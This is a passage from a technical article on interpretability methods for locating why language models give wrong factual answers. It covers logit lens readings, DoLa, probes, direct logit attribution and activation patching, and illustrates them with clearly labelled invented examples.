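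The evidence that "failed selection" involves suppression is weaker than the name suggests. The lens readings come from the subject's position, so they do not show whether the true answer ever led at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The threshold is also loose. In Llama-2, a token passes if it ranks in the top 320 in at least one of 32 layers. If ranks were random and independent across layers, an arbitrary token would pass 28% of the time. "Paris" will also rank high for almost any French subject. Relative to the subject's other attributes, the upper attention layers wrote less in favour of the true answer than they did on correct queries, but weak delivery or a promoted rival would produce the same result.

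### When a known fact fails to appear

Jiang and colleagues looked at the last position, which makes their results easier to compare with the rise-and-fall pattern. Their main model was Llama-2-7B-chat. For the mathematician Isaac Barrow, it correctly completed the prompt "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but it responded to "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" by saying that this was not clear from the biographical information. Such evasive replies were not unusual. Of about 200 errors they sorted by hand, 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant, so only about half were false answers in the strict sense.

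Researchers plotted three probabilities across the model's 32 layers: the right answer on a phrasing that worked, the right answer on a phrasing that failed, and the wrong output on the phrasing that failed. Under the tuned lens, the probability of the right answer on a working phrasing stayed near zero at first, then jumped at around layer 20. Wrong outputs lacked this jump and often had some probability from the earliest layers, before the model could have finished processing the question. Because of how the tuned lens is trained, this early probability may only reflect what usually follows a phrase like "It is".

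In most failures, the right answer did not appear to rise at all. It ranked first among all tokens in 31% of cases on phrasings that failed and 78% on phrasings that worked. These figures seem to be averages of each relation's best layer, so the share of failures in which the right answer ranked first at *some* layer could be higher. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model usually fails to retrieve the fact. But they show an example that fits the rise-and-fall pattern, in which the right answer became about as probable as in the successful run, then less probable in later layers.

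They also projected each layer's attention and MLP outputs onto the unembedding rows for the right and wrong tokens. In failed runs, the last MLP layers lowered the right token's logit and contributed heavily to the wrong output, more than attention did. An experimenter who looked only for suppressor heads in this model could miss the larger direct effect of these MLP layers.

A simple classifier used the shape of the output token's curve to separate right from wrong outputs with 88% accuracy. But the classifier does not use the right answer, so it cannot distinguish a fact that the model retrieved and then lost from one it never retrieved.

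### DoLa and the assumption that facts rise late

The idea that layers differ in how factual they are also underlies a method for improving outputs. DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, favours tokens that gain the most probability between an earlier layer and the last one. It rests on the hypothesis that the later layers add factual knowledge, but sometimes not enough to put the right answer first. At each step it applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers and picks the layer $P$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token by

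$$F(t) = \log \frac{q_L(t)}{q_P(t)}, \qquad \hat p(t) = \mathrm{softmax}(F)(t)$$

where $q_L$ and $q_P$ are the probabilities at the last layer and at layer $P$. Tokens whose final probability falls below a set fraction of the highest one drop out, because otherwise a very unlikely token could win through a large relative gain.

DoLa assumes nearly the opposite of a rise-and-fall pattern. Suppose "Helsinki" has 46% at layer 10 and 20% at the output, while "the" goes from 5% to 30%. If DoLa contrasts the output with layer 10, the ratio is 0.43 for "Helsinki" and 6 for "the", so it strengthens the change that displaced the city. If it uses an early layer where both tokens have 0.1%, the ratios are 200 and 300, and "the" stays ahead. Recovering an answer that peaked and then fell requires a method that returns to the earlier layer's prediction instead of subtracting it.

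Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and a second test based on news text. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy did not improve for the other eight models, and for Qwen 2 72B it fell from 44% to 39%, even with the best settings they found. They also found that DoLa's original evaluation had left out the final softmax on some measures, which made the gains on Llama 7B look larger.

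Their explanation is that not all models show the pattern DoLa relies on. In the layer plots, the correct and incorrect answers both had low probability in early layers and began to rise at the same layer, so contrasting with an earlier layer did little to separate them. For anyone searching for suppressed facts, this means a pattern found in Llama 7B may be absent from other model families and even from the next generation of Llama.

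Ranade's TRACE tries to choose a correction for each prompt, on the grounds that intermediate layers are sometimes more truthful than the last layer and sometimes less. Depending on how the candidates' scores change across layers, it adjusts the final scores, returns to an earlier state or uses the layer with the clearest ranking. Ranade reports gains in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark. DoLa's failures are consistent with the argument against one fixed correction, but the tequila question shows that a switch back to an earlier answer can be scored as correct even when it restores an error.

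### How much more the internal states contain

If models often knew an answer but lost it before output, a classifier trained on their internal states should be much more accurate than the models' own answers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained a linear classifier, or probe, to pick the right option from the residual stream and compared its accuracy with the model's own. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

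| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | +21.3 | +19.6 |

On most of the knowledge benchmarks, the probe found almost no knowledge that the model had failed to use. The large gap on TruthfulQA may reflect knowledge that a popular misconception overrides. The probe could also have learned what truthful options in that dataset tend to look like, since it was trained on the correct labels. The probes are linear and the prompts list the options, so these results do not rule out unused knowledge on open-ended questions.

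Rana's comparison of near misses with other errors suggests the same for open questions. The position of the internal state at the layer where the model's answer first becomes readable separated the two groups about as well as the right answer's rank in the final output did. In near misses, the right answer typically ranked first or second at that layer, often just behind the answer the model eventually gave. If the right answer ranked second both at that middle layer and in the final output, it did not rise and then fall.

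Ruscio and Thompson found more evidence of hidden facts, using open questions that were often about obscure people and works. They call a failure readable if the right answer's best score in the middle layers beats every decoy's best score. They drew up to eight decoys from the answers to other questions of the same type. With the logit lens, 23% to 42% of failures in eight models were readable. With a trained probe, 27% to 31% were readable, compared with only 10% to 15% for an identical probe trained on random labels. A random choice among nine candidates would succeed 11% of the time, so this control performed near chance, as expected. Only 10% to 16% of failures were readable with all three of the logit lens, the tuned lens and the trained probe.

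These numbers don't measure how many facts were suppressed, because the right answer only has to beat the decoys. The decoys need not include the false answer that the model gave, and the right answer need not score highest in the whole vocabulary at any layer. Readable failures were also no easier to repair. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right answer's score at the output to a level typical of successful runs, 83% to 92% of all failures switched to the right first token, but readable failures switched less often than unreadable ones that had started with a similar deficit. Only 31% to 38% of the failures became fully correct answers, so the model often completes the wrong name even after its first token is corrected.

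An earlier version of their paper contained the double-normalisation error. The reconstructed top token matched the model's real one in 16% to 88% of cases before the correction, depending on the model, and in 96% to 100% after it. They withdrew a claim that models fall into two groups according to why they fail.

### How often do wrong answers rise and fall?

The main number still missing from this evidence is a base rate for how often losing wrong candidates lead at some layer and then fall. When a model answers "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", for example, "Canberra" may have led at layer 20 and "Melbourne" at layer 18. If the right answer leads and then falls in 30% of failures, but each losing wrong candidate does so about as often, the pattern shows only that candidates compete, not that the model lost knowledge.

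To measure this, the experimenter fixes a set of candidates for each prompt and a window of layers in advance. For each candidate $c$ that is not the final output, let $R(c)$ be 1 if $c$ has the highest lens score in the set at some layer in the window, and 0 otherwise. Across all the false answers, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \Pr\big(R(\text{right answer})=1\big) - \Pr\big(R(\text{wrong candidate})=1\big)$$

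Only a clearly positive $\Delta$ suggests that the model loses true answers in particular. The wrong candidates have to be plausible for the subject. "Melbourne" is a fair comparison for "Canberra", but against "Tokyo", almost any Australian city would look like hidden knowledge. Leading at a single layer is a weak requirement. If one of five candidates took the lead at random in each of ten layers, each would have an 89% chance of leading at least once. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but it is safer to require a lead over several consecutive layers.

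None of these studies reports this comparison for false answers to factual prompts. Ruscio and Thompson come closest with their decoys, but they test readability, not whether an answer takes the lead and later loses it. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) offers a convenient format because it uses the logit lens to rank all four options of a multiple-choice question at every layer and groups them by their final rank. It reports average paths for the options that finished second, third or fourth, but counting temporary leads would require the individual paths.

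It also matters how often a wrong candidate leads partway through runs that end with the right answer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) examined 278 pairs of contexts that differed only in an element such as a negation, and found that logit-lens readings could favour the wrong side in the middle layers before the last layers produced the right decision. Those tasks did not involve factual recall, but the data to count such cases for facts may already exist. Jiang and colleagues plotted the wrong output token only for the phrasing that failed. Plotting it for the phrasing that worked would show how often the late layers remove a false answer, and so whether late reversals harm factual answers more often than they correct them.

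## Dividing the fall among heads and MLP layers

Suppose a logit lens plot shows "Canberra" losing its lead over "Sydney" in the last layer of GPT-2 small. That layer contains twelve attention heads and an MLP, and the plot doesn't show which of them caused the change. Direct logit attribution calculates each component's share of the change by scoring its output separately.

### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

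Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for "Canberra" and "Sydney". The final logit difference is

$$D_L = (w_A - w_B)\cdot \mathrm{LN}(r_L) = \frac{d\cdot r_L}{\sigma_L} + (w_A - w_B)\cdot\beta$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the final vector's entries and $\beta$ is the learned shift. To get $d$, we multiply each coordinate of $w_A - w_B$ by the learned scale $\gamma$ and then subtract the average of the results from every coordinate. Because $r_L$ is a sum, $d\cdot r_L$ splits into one dot product per component, and a component with output $c$ gets the score

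$$C(c) = \frac{d\cdot c}{\sigma_L}$$

with $\sigma_L$ held at its value from the original run.

A fall is a change since some earlier layer $l$, and the logit lens divides that layer's vector by its own standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The change therefore has an extra term:

$$D_L - D_l = \sum_{c\ \text{after}\ l} \frac{d\cdot c}{\sigma_L} + \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_L}-\frac{1}{\sigma_l}\right) d\cdot r_l$$

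The last term is the effect of rescaling, which can shrink a lead even if no component wrote anything about either city. Without this term, the scores won't add up to the drop on the plot.

In an invented example with no learned shift, the logits after layer 10 are 12.0 for "Canberra" and 10.0 for "Sydney". Layer 11 raises the standard deviation from 9 to 10, which by itself reduces both logits by a tenth. At the output, the logits are 9.9 for "Canberra" and 10.9 for "Sydney", so the logit difference has fallen from +2.0 to −1.0.

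| Source of the change | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra minus Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| MLP11 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| L11H5 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Rescaling | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Nine other heads together | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| L11H8 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Total | −2.1 | +0.9 | −3.0 |

L11H2 accounts for the largest share of the fall in the table, with MLP11 close behind. Subtracting L11H2's contribution from the sum would put "Canberra" ahead again by 0.3, and subtracting MLP11's would do so by 0.1, so the table doesn't identify a single cause. The separate columns show that L11H2 mostly lowers "Canberra", while L11H5 mostly raises "Sydney".

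### What fixing the scale leaves out

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from holding $\sigma_L$ fixed. For each head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted its output from the final vector, recomputed the normalisation and recorded the change in the correct token's logit, which is the head's true direct effect. Over 1,000 passages, direct logit attribution was off by 49% of the effect's average size. The error was zero in GPT-2 models that they fine-tuned to work without the varying scale.

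The 49% figure may be too pessimistic when two cities have nearly equal logits. If removing a component changes the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the error is the remaining score, $d\cdot(r_L - c)$, multiplied by $1/\sigma - 1/\sigma'$. Baroni and colleagues tested single logits, which can be large. When two logits are nearly equal, the remaining score for their difference is usually small, so the error is usually small too.

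Some neurons act mainly by changing the normalisation scale. Baroni and colleagues examined three neurons in the final MLP of GPT-2 medium that affect all the logits about equally. Fixing each neuron's activation at its average made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without normalisation. In the Canberra table, such a neuron would have a score near zero, and its effect would appear in the rescaling row. Rescaling alone can't reverse a lead unless the learned shift favours the rival.

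The modified models are overconfident. In the medium size, their average output entropy is 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original GPT-2. This makes them less suitable for studying late suppression, because the original's late layers may suppress the answer partly to reduce confidence.

### Heads and MLP layers in a counting task

Scoring only the heads will always make a head look most responsible for the fall. A study of letter counting, where the prompt contains both the word and the letter, illustrates why the MLP layers should be scored too. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

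The models had information about the count, since linear probes could read it from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. To see what happened there, Datta and colleagues took about 100 wrong answers per model and applied the logit lens before and after each attention layer and MLP. They measured how much each one widened the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the correct count.

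| Widening of the gap, in percentage points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | 4 | negligible |
| Final attention layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Final MLP | 8 | 7.5 |

In Llama's last layer, nearly all the change comes from the MLP, so a search for a suppressor head there would find almost nothing. In Qwen, attention and the MLP contribute about equally. A head should therefore count as the cause only if it contributes more than the MLP layers as well as the other heads.

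These figures measure changes in probability, which divide the fall differently from direct logit attribution. Suppose two components each cut an answer's lead over its only rival by 2 logits, first from 4 to 2 and then from 2 to 0. The first lowers the answer's probability by 10 percentage points and the second by 38, simply because it acts later. This could overstate the final MLP's share of the fall, since it acts after the final attention layer, though the bias can reverse once the answer is far behind.

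The gap can also widen without the correct count losing probability. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen's final layer raised the probability of its habitual answer by about 30%. If that means percentage points on the same prompts, the correct count must have gained about 13 points, since the gap grew by only 17. The final layer would then have promoted a rival more strongly than the correct count, without suppressing the correct count.

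The role of the one head they suspect, Qwen's L32H4, is also uncertain. Copying its activation from a prompt with the desired answer made the result 10% to 15% worse. They place the head in the final layer, but Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so under the usual numbering L32 is three layers before the last. The head may therefore have nothing to do with the 9 points from final-layer attention.

### Evidence from other tasks

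In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) also attributed errors mainly to MLP layers, this time in larger models. They studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, direct logit attribution pointed to a few late MLP layers. That analysis covered only MLP layers, so they tested candidate heads by zeroing them one at a time, which changed the result by at most 0.46 logits.

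This is weaker evidence against the heads than it seems. Removing the relevant direction from a single MLP layer also did almost nothing, except in the last layers of Llama-3.3-70B. In that model, the wrong sign's lead fell sharply only when the direction was removed from five MLP layers together, dropping by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals. The heads could be redundant in the same way.

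Agarwal and colleagues also compared each layer's scores when the model wrote plus and when it wrote minus. In Qwen2.5-72B, two late MLP layers favoured minus even when the model correctly wrote plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, a late layer favoured whichever sign the model was already writing. The same comparison would help with factual errors. If L11H2 lowers "Canberra" by the same amount when the model answers correctly, then L11H2 alone doesn't explain why the model sometimes fails.

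However, late suppression does not always come from MLP layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first conjectured that MLP layers 28 to 35 suppressed the correct answer in a task of choosing "short" or "long". But no single MLP layer had a large enough effect when its output was patched, and attention contributed more strongly to the decision than the MLP layers did.

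How finely the experimenter divides the layers also matters. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applied direct logit attribution to 50 small transformers trained on a number theory problem. The second layer's MLP contributed 7.5 times as much as an individual head, but a whole MLP is a much larger unit than one head. A fairer comparison is with all the heads together, which accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

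### Useful outputs with no visible answer

A component can also change the outcome even when its output looks irrelevant. In GPT-2 small, MLP10 moves the capital ahead of the country, but Lv and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only 0.048 between its output and the country's unembedding row, and 0.034 for the capital's. When they applied the logit lens to that output alone, both words had a probability of about zero. They therefore advise caution in applying the logit lens to single components.

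"Paris" overtakes "France" as soon as MLP10 adds its output, so this is still a direct effect, but softmax and cosine similarity can obscure it. Softmax compares each word with the whole vocabulary, so if the MLP's output raises some unrelated tokens much more, both "France" and "Paris" will appear to get no support from it. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and here it is slightly higher for "France", which wrongly suggests that MLP10 favors the country.

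A score for "Paris" minus "France" avoids both problems. If "France" leads before the MLP and "Paris" leads after it, the MLP's contribution to the difference must be positive and larger than the earlier lead of "France", apart from the learned shift. This calculation should use the normalisation scale right after layer 10, because later layers may change the difference again.

Direct logit attribution misses effects that pass through a later component. L10H0 brings the country name to the last position, where MLP10 uses it to produce the capital. The head's score for the capital includes only what the head writes directly toward that word, and the method credits the conversion to MLP10. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that no linear projection can detect a head whose output favours the answer only after an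 MLP has transformed it.

The same gap affects suppression in the Canberra table, where MLP11 reads the stream after the heads have written to it. L11H2's total effect is −2.4, almost twice its score of −1.3, if MLP11's −1.1 is entirely a response to the head, but only −1.3 if MLP11 acts independently. The table is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention such as ablation.

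### Clean-up that looks like suppression

A negative score can also come from a component that only cancels something written earlier, which Elhage and colleagues suspected some heads of doing. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model.

They measured how much of head L0H2's output remained at each later point in the residual stream. If $b$ is the head's output and $r$ the stream, the measure is

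$$\frac{r\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which is near 1 if the stream still contains the output and near 0 if it has gone. It stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1 and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads were writing in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91% of L0H2's output. When Janiak and colleagues kept L0H2's output from affecting what those six heads copied, the measure stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to L0H2.

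Direct logit attribution counts L0H2's output and its removal by the six heads as separate contributions. Across 30 text samples, L0H2's score for the model's top two tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the six heads' score that came from this removal. L0H2 can look important to a prediction without using the sentence to make it. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and L0H2's score favours "bottom" over "top". That score barely changed when Janiak and colleagues gave L0H2 unrelated text as input, whereas the scores of other high-ranking heads changed a lot.

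Clean-up could also produce a false rise-and-fall pattern. Suppose an early head always writes something that happens to add 1.5 logits to "Canberra" relative to "Sydney", and later heads remove 1.4 of it. The logit lens shows "Canberra" rising and then falling, and the later heads have negative scores, although the model never retrieved the capital. Ablating only the later heads would leave the 1.5-logit gain in place and make them look like suppressors. Removing the early head's contribution as well would leave the final logit difference only 0.1 from its original value.

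Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because accidental effects tend to cancel in the average. They also recommend adding activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in a very small model, so it doesn't show how often clean-up causes negative scores in GPT-2 or larger models.

### What attention weights leave out

It is tempting to skip these calculations and look for a head that attends strongly to the relevant word. But attention weights show only where a head reads. The score of what it writes can be split by the position it reads from:

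$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(\alpha_j\, W_O v_j\right)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to that position, and $u_y$ is the answer's unembedding row. Gema and colleagues based Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) on this formula, to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. LOCOS compares the contribution from the relevant passage with that from an equal length of other text, and averages the difference over correct answers.

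In their illustration, the model has to answer "Yuki" using a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score for "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that score, so ranking the heads by attention would put the wrong one first.

Disabling the 50 heads that LOCOS ranked highest in Qwen3-8B, by replacing the vectors that direct their attention with averages, lowered a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by an established method, which looks for heads that attend to the same token the model then outputs, lowered it only to 0.292. Part of the improvement came from comparing passages, because the same comparison using attention weights alone lowered the score to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads from this attention-only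 version lowered the score more than disabling the top 20 from LOCOS (to 0.118 against 0.369).

These heads retrieve information from the prompt, and disabling them left the recall of stored facts almost unchanged. The formula can still help with a suspected suppressor. Splitting L11H2's −1.2 for "Canberra" by position would show whether it comes from "Australia" or from the first token of the prompt, which many heads attend to by default. A negative LOCOS score means only that more of the head's support for the answer comes from outside the relevant passage, so it is not in itself a sign of suppression.

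The ranking also poorly predicts the effect of patching any one head. When Gema and colleagues patched heads individually, only two of the ten heads with the largest effects in Qwen3-8B were also in LOCOS's top ten, and only three in Gemma-3-12B.

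## Tracing the cause by swapping activations between runs

Activation patching tests what a model would have output if one of its components had behaved differently, which direct logit attribution can't show. The experimenter saves an activation from one run, writes it over the corresponding activation in another, lets the rest of the network recompute, and measures how the output changes. Researchers use causal tracing, the best-known version for factual recall, to find states that help a model reach a correct answer. Finding heads that prevent a correct answer requires a different pair of runs.

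### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", the experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves the state at every token and layer.
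2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise is three times as large as the embeddings' standard deviation, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the state at one token and layer with its clean value. Later layers compute normally from there.

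Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of it one restored state repairs.

Meng and colleagues took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly and used ten noise samples for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, for a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. The largest average indirect effects were:

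| What they restored | Where | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One residual stream state, at layer 15 | Subject's last token | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Subject's last token | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Subject's last token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Prompt's last token | 8.0 |

They restored MLP and attention outputs in groups of ten because restoring one at a time had almost no effect. The 8.7-point gain is less certain because, in their appendix, restoring the layer 15 state brought the probability to 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.

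"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts at the subject's last token, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. To check the role of the MLP layers, the researchers restored a clean state but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. So the early states matter mainly because of how the MLP layers process them.

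### Why causal tracing does not find suppressors

Causal tracing starts from questions the model answers correctly, so any suppression by a head was too weak to make those answers wrong. When the model is wrong, the right answer already has a low probability in the clean run, so adding noise can't lower it much. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *SCIURus* when they traced Llama and Gemma models. They left out confidently wrong answers, such as one about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, because they could not meaningfully select components that contributed to correctness.

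Restoring all the heads in ten layers at once also mixes any suppressor with the heads that help.

A negative indirect effect, where restoring a clean state makes the right answer less likely than in the corrupted run, can still hint at suppression. Meng and colleagues saw this on average in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, for states before the subject's last token. Teplica and colleagues found it for the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", where restoring the state at "Google" made the answer "Google" less likely. The pattern was common when the answer appeared in the question. Later heads might be suppressing a word that is already in the prompt, but the experiment restored whole states and did not test individual heads.

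### Pairing a failing prompt with one that works

It is more useful to compare a failure with a prompt about the same fact that the model answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only the components that process the difference between two prompts. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation finds components that handle the language. To study why a model gets Australia's capital wrong, we should therefore keep the country and the right answer fixed and change only the wording. This adapts their advice to factual errors and is not an experiment they ran.

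Suppose GPT-2 small completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" and "The capital city of Australia is" with "Canberra". The extra word shifts the later tokens by one position, but this doesn't matter if we patch only the last position, which holds "is" in both prompts. Let $D$ be the logit of "Canberra" minus that of "Sydney". In this invented example, $D$ is −1.0 on the failing prompt, as in the earlier table of layer 11, and +2.0 on the working one.

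We run each prompt once and save every head's output at "is". Then we patch one head at a time in both directions:

$$\text{repair}_h = D(\text{failing run with } h \text{ from working run}) - D(\text{failing run})$$

$$\text{damage}_h = D(\text{working run}) - D(\text{working run with } h \text{ from failing run})$$

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so this takes 288 patched runs per pair. Four heads might give these values of $D$:

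| Patched head | Failing prompt | Working prompt | Repair | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | +2.0 | | |
| L11H2 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| L11H5 | −0.9 | +1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L9H4 | +0.2 | +1.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| L10H3 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

L11H2 is the best candidate for a suppressor. Replacing its output in the failing run with its output from the working run puts "Canberra" ahead, and the reverse swap removes most of Canberra's lead in the working run.

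L11H5 adds 0.9 to the logit of "Sydney" (see the earlier table), but patching it changes almost nothing because it does nearly the same on both prompts. It contributes to the error but isn't the reason only one wording fails. The paired design will also miss any head that suppresses the answer equally in both runs.

The other two heads show why it helps to patch in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to logic gates. L9H4 acts like an input to an OR gate: supplying its working output helps the failing run, but removing it from the working run has little effect because another head does the same job. L10H3 acts like an input to an AND gate. Removing it disrupts the working run, but supplying it to the failing run has no effect while a second necessary part is missing. Patching only the failing run would therefore have suggested that L10H3 was irrelevant. This makes it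 a counterexample to *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts that treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere.

### Is the head harmful, or only less helpful?

Patching L11H2 replaces one output with another, so the result depends on the difference between them. A repair of 1.4 could mean that the head lowers "Canberra" on the failing prompt and does nothing on the working one. It could also mean that the head does nothing on the failing prompt and promotes "Canberra" on the working one, in which case it isn't a suppressor. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) cautions that when patching a component makes one reading of an idiom more likely, the component is not required for that reading and "may even inhibit" it.

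Direct logit attribution can help separate the two cases. If L11H2's score for "Canberra" minus "Sydney" is −1.3 on the failing prompt and −0.1 on the working one, the head is harmful on the failing prompt. We can also ablate the head by replacing its output on the failing prompt with its average output over many prompts about capitals. If this repairs the answer nearly as well as patching in the output from the working prompt, the failing output was the problem.

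The two logits also need checking separately because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, a patch can improve the logit difference just by damaging the model. The failing run strongly favours the wrong answer, so anything that makes the output more uniform will bring that answer down. In our example, patching L11H2 raises "Canberra" from 9.9 to 11.2 and lowers "Sydney" from 10.9 to 10.8, so nearly all the change is in the right answer. If "Canberra" had stayed at 9.9 and "Sydney" had fallen to 9.5, $D$ would also be +0.4, but we would have no evidence that the head writes against "Canberra".

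One pair can only suggest a candidate head. Among 144 heads, a few may have large effects on a particular pair by chance or because of a quirk of the word "city". It is safer to choose the head using half the pairs and measure its effect on the other half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that a saved value may not fit the context where the experimenter inserts it. It recommends combining patching with ablation and held-out examples, because none of the three is strong evidence alone.

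### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including the responses of later components, while path patching restricts the change to one route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name when a sentence mentions two people. If Mary and John go to a shop together and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".

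To measure a head's direct effect on the output, the experimenter replaces that head's output with its value from a second prompt and holds all other heads at their original values. The MLP layers still respond, so "direct" means that the effect doesn't pass through another head. To measure the effect on a particular later head, the experimenter uses the same method to compute the input that head would receive, such as its query (the vector that determines where it attends), then inserts only that input into the original run and lets everything after it recompute.

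In the Australia example, L9H4 has a repair of 1.2. Suppose its direct effect is about zero, but patching only the route from L9H4 to L11H2's query raises $D$ by 1.0. Then L9H4 matters mainly because it changes where L11H2 attends. On the failing prompt, L9H4's output allows L11H2 to attend to "Australia" and suppress "Canberra", whereas its output from the working run would have made L11H2 attend elsewhere. An experimenter who looked only at total effects might count L9H4 and L11H2 as two separate suppressors.

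Wang and colleagues took replacement outputs from sentences with three random names, which don't contain the information needed to pick "Mary". Path patching L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 to the output sharply reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. Patching L10H7 and L11H10 increased it, so these two heads normally reduce that lead. Without patching, the model still gave the right name a higher logit in 99.3% of cases, and the average lead was 3.56 logits, so a head that lowers the right name's lead can be active even when the model answers correctly.

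*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned the method into a test of whether an explanation is complete. The experimenter lists every route thought to matter, feeds all the other routes activations from a different input, and measures how much the result changes. If the explanation is complete, the result should not change. A simple account of how two heads in a small two-layer model continue repeated text explained only 28% of the heads' effect, and adding more routes raised this to 49%. The paper stresses that such a result holds only for the stated set of prompts.

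### Noise or another prompt

The type of corruption can change which components look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared Gaussian noise, which Meng and colleagues used, with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower by the Colosseum. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs had a clear peak around layer 16. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement subjects.

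Noise may produce internal states that never occur in the model's normal use. In the task with Mary and John, the heads that copy the right name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on it in clean prompts. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that control this attention recovered only about half of the lost logit difference when the prompt was corrupted with noise, but all of it when the corrupted prompt used swapped names.

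Noise also made L0H10 look harmful, although earlier evidence shows that the head helps with this task. Swapping names didn't produce this error, which is a strong reason to use real prompts in both runs when looking for suppressors. Zhang and Nanda recommend real prompts wherever possible, but they do not claim that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement prompts gave the sharper peak.

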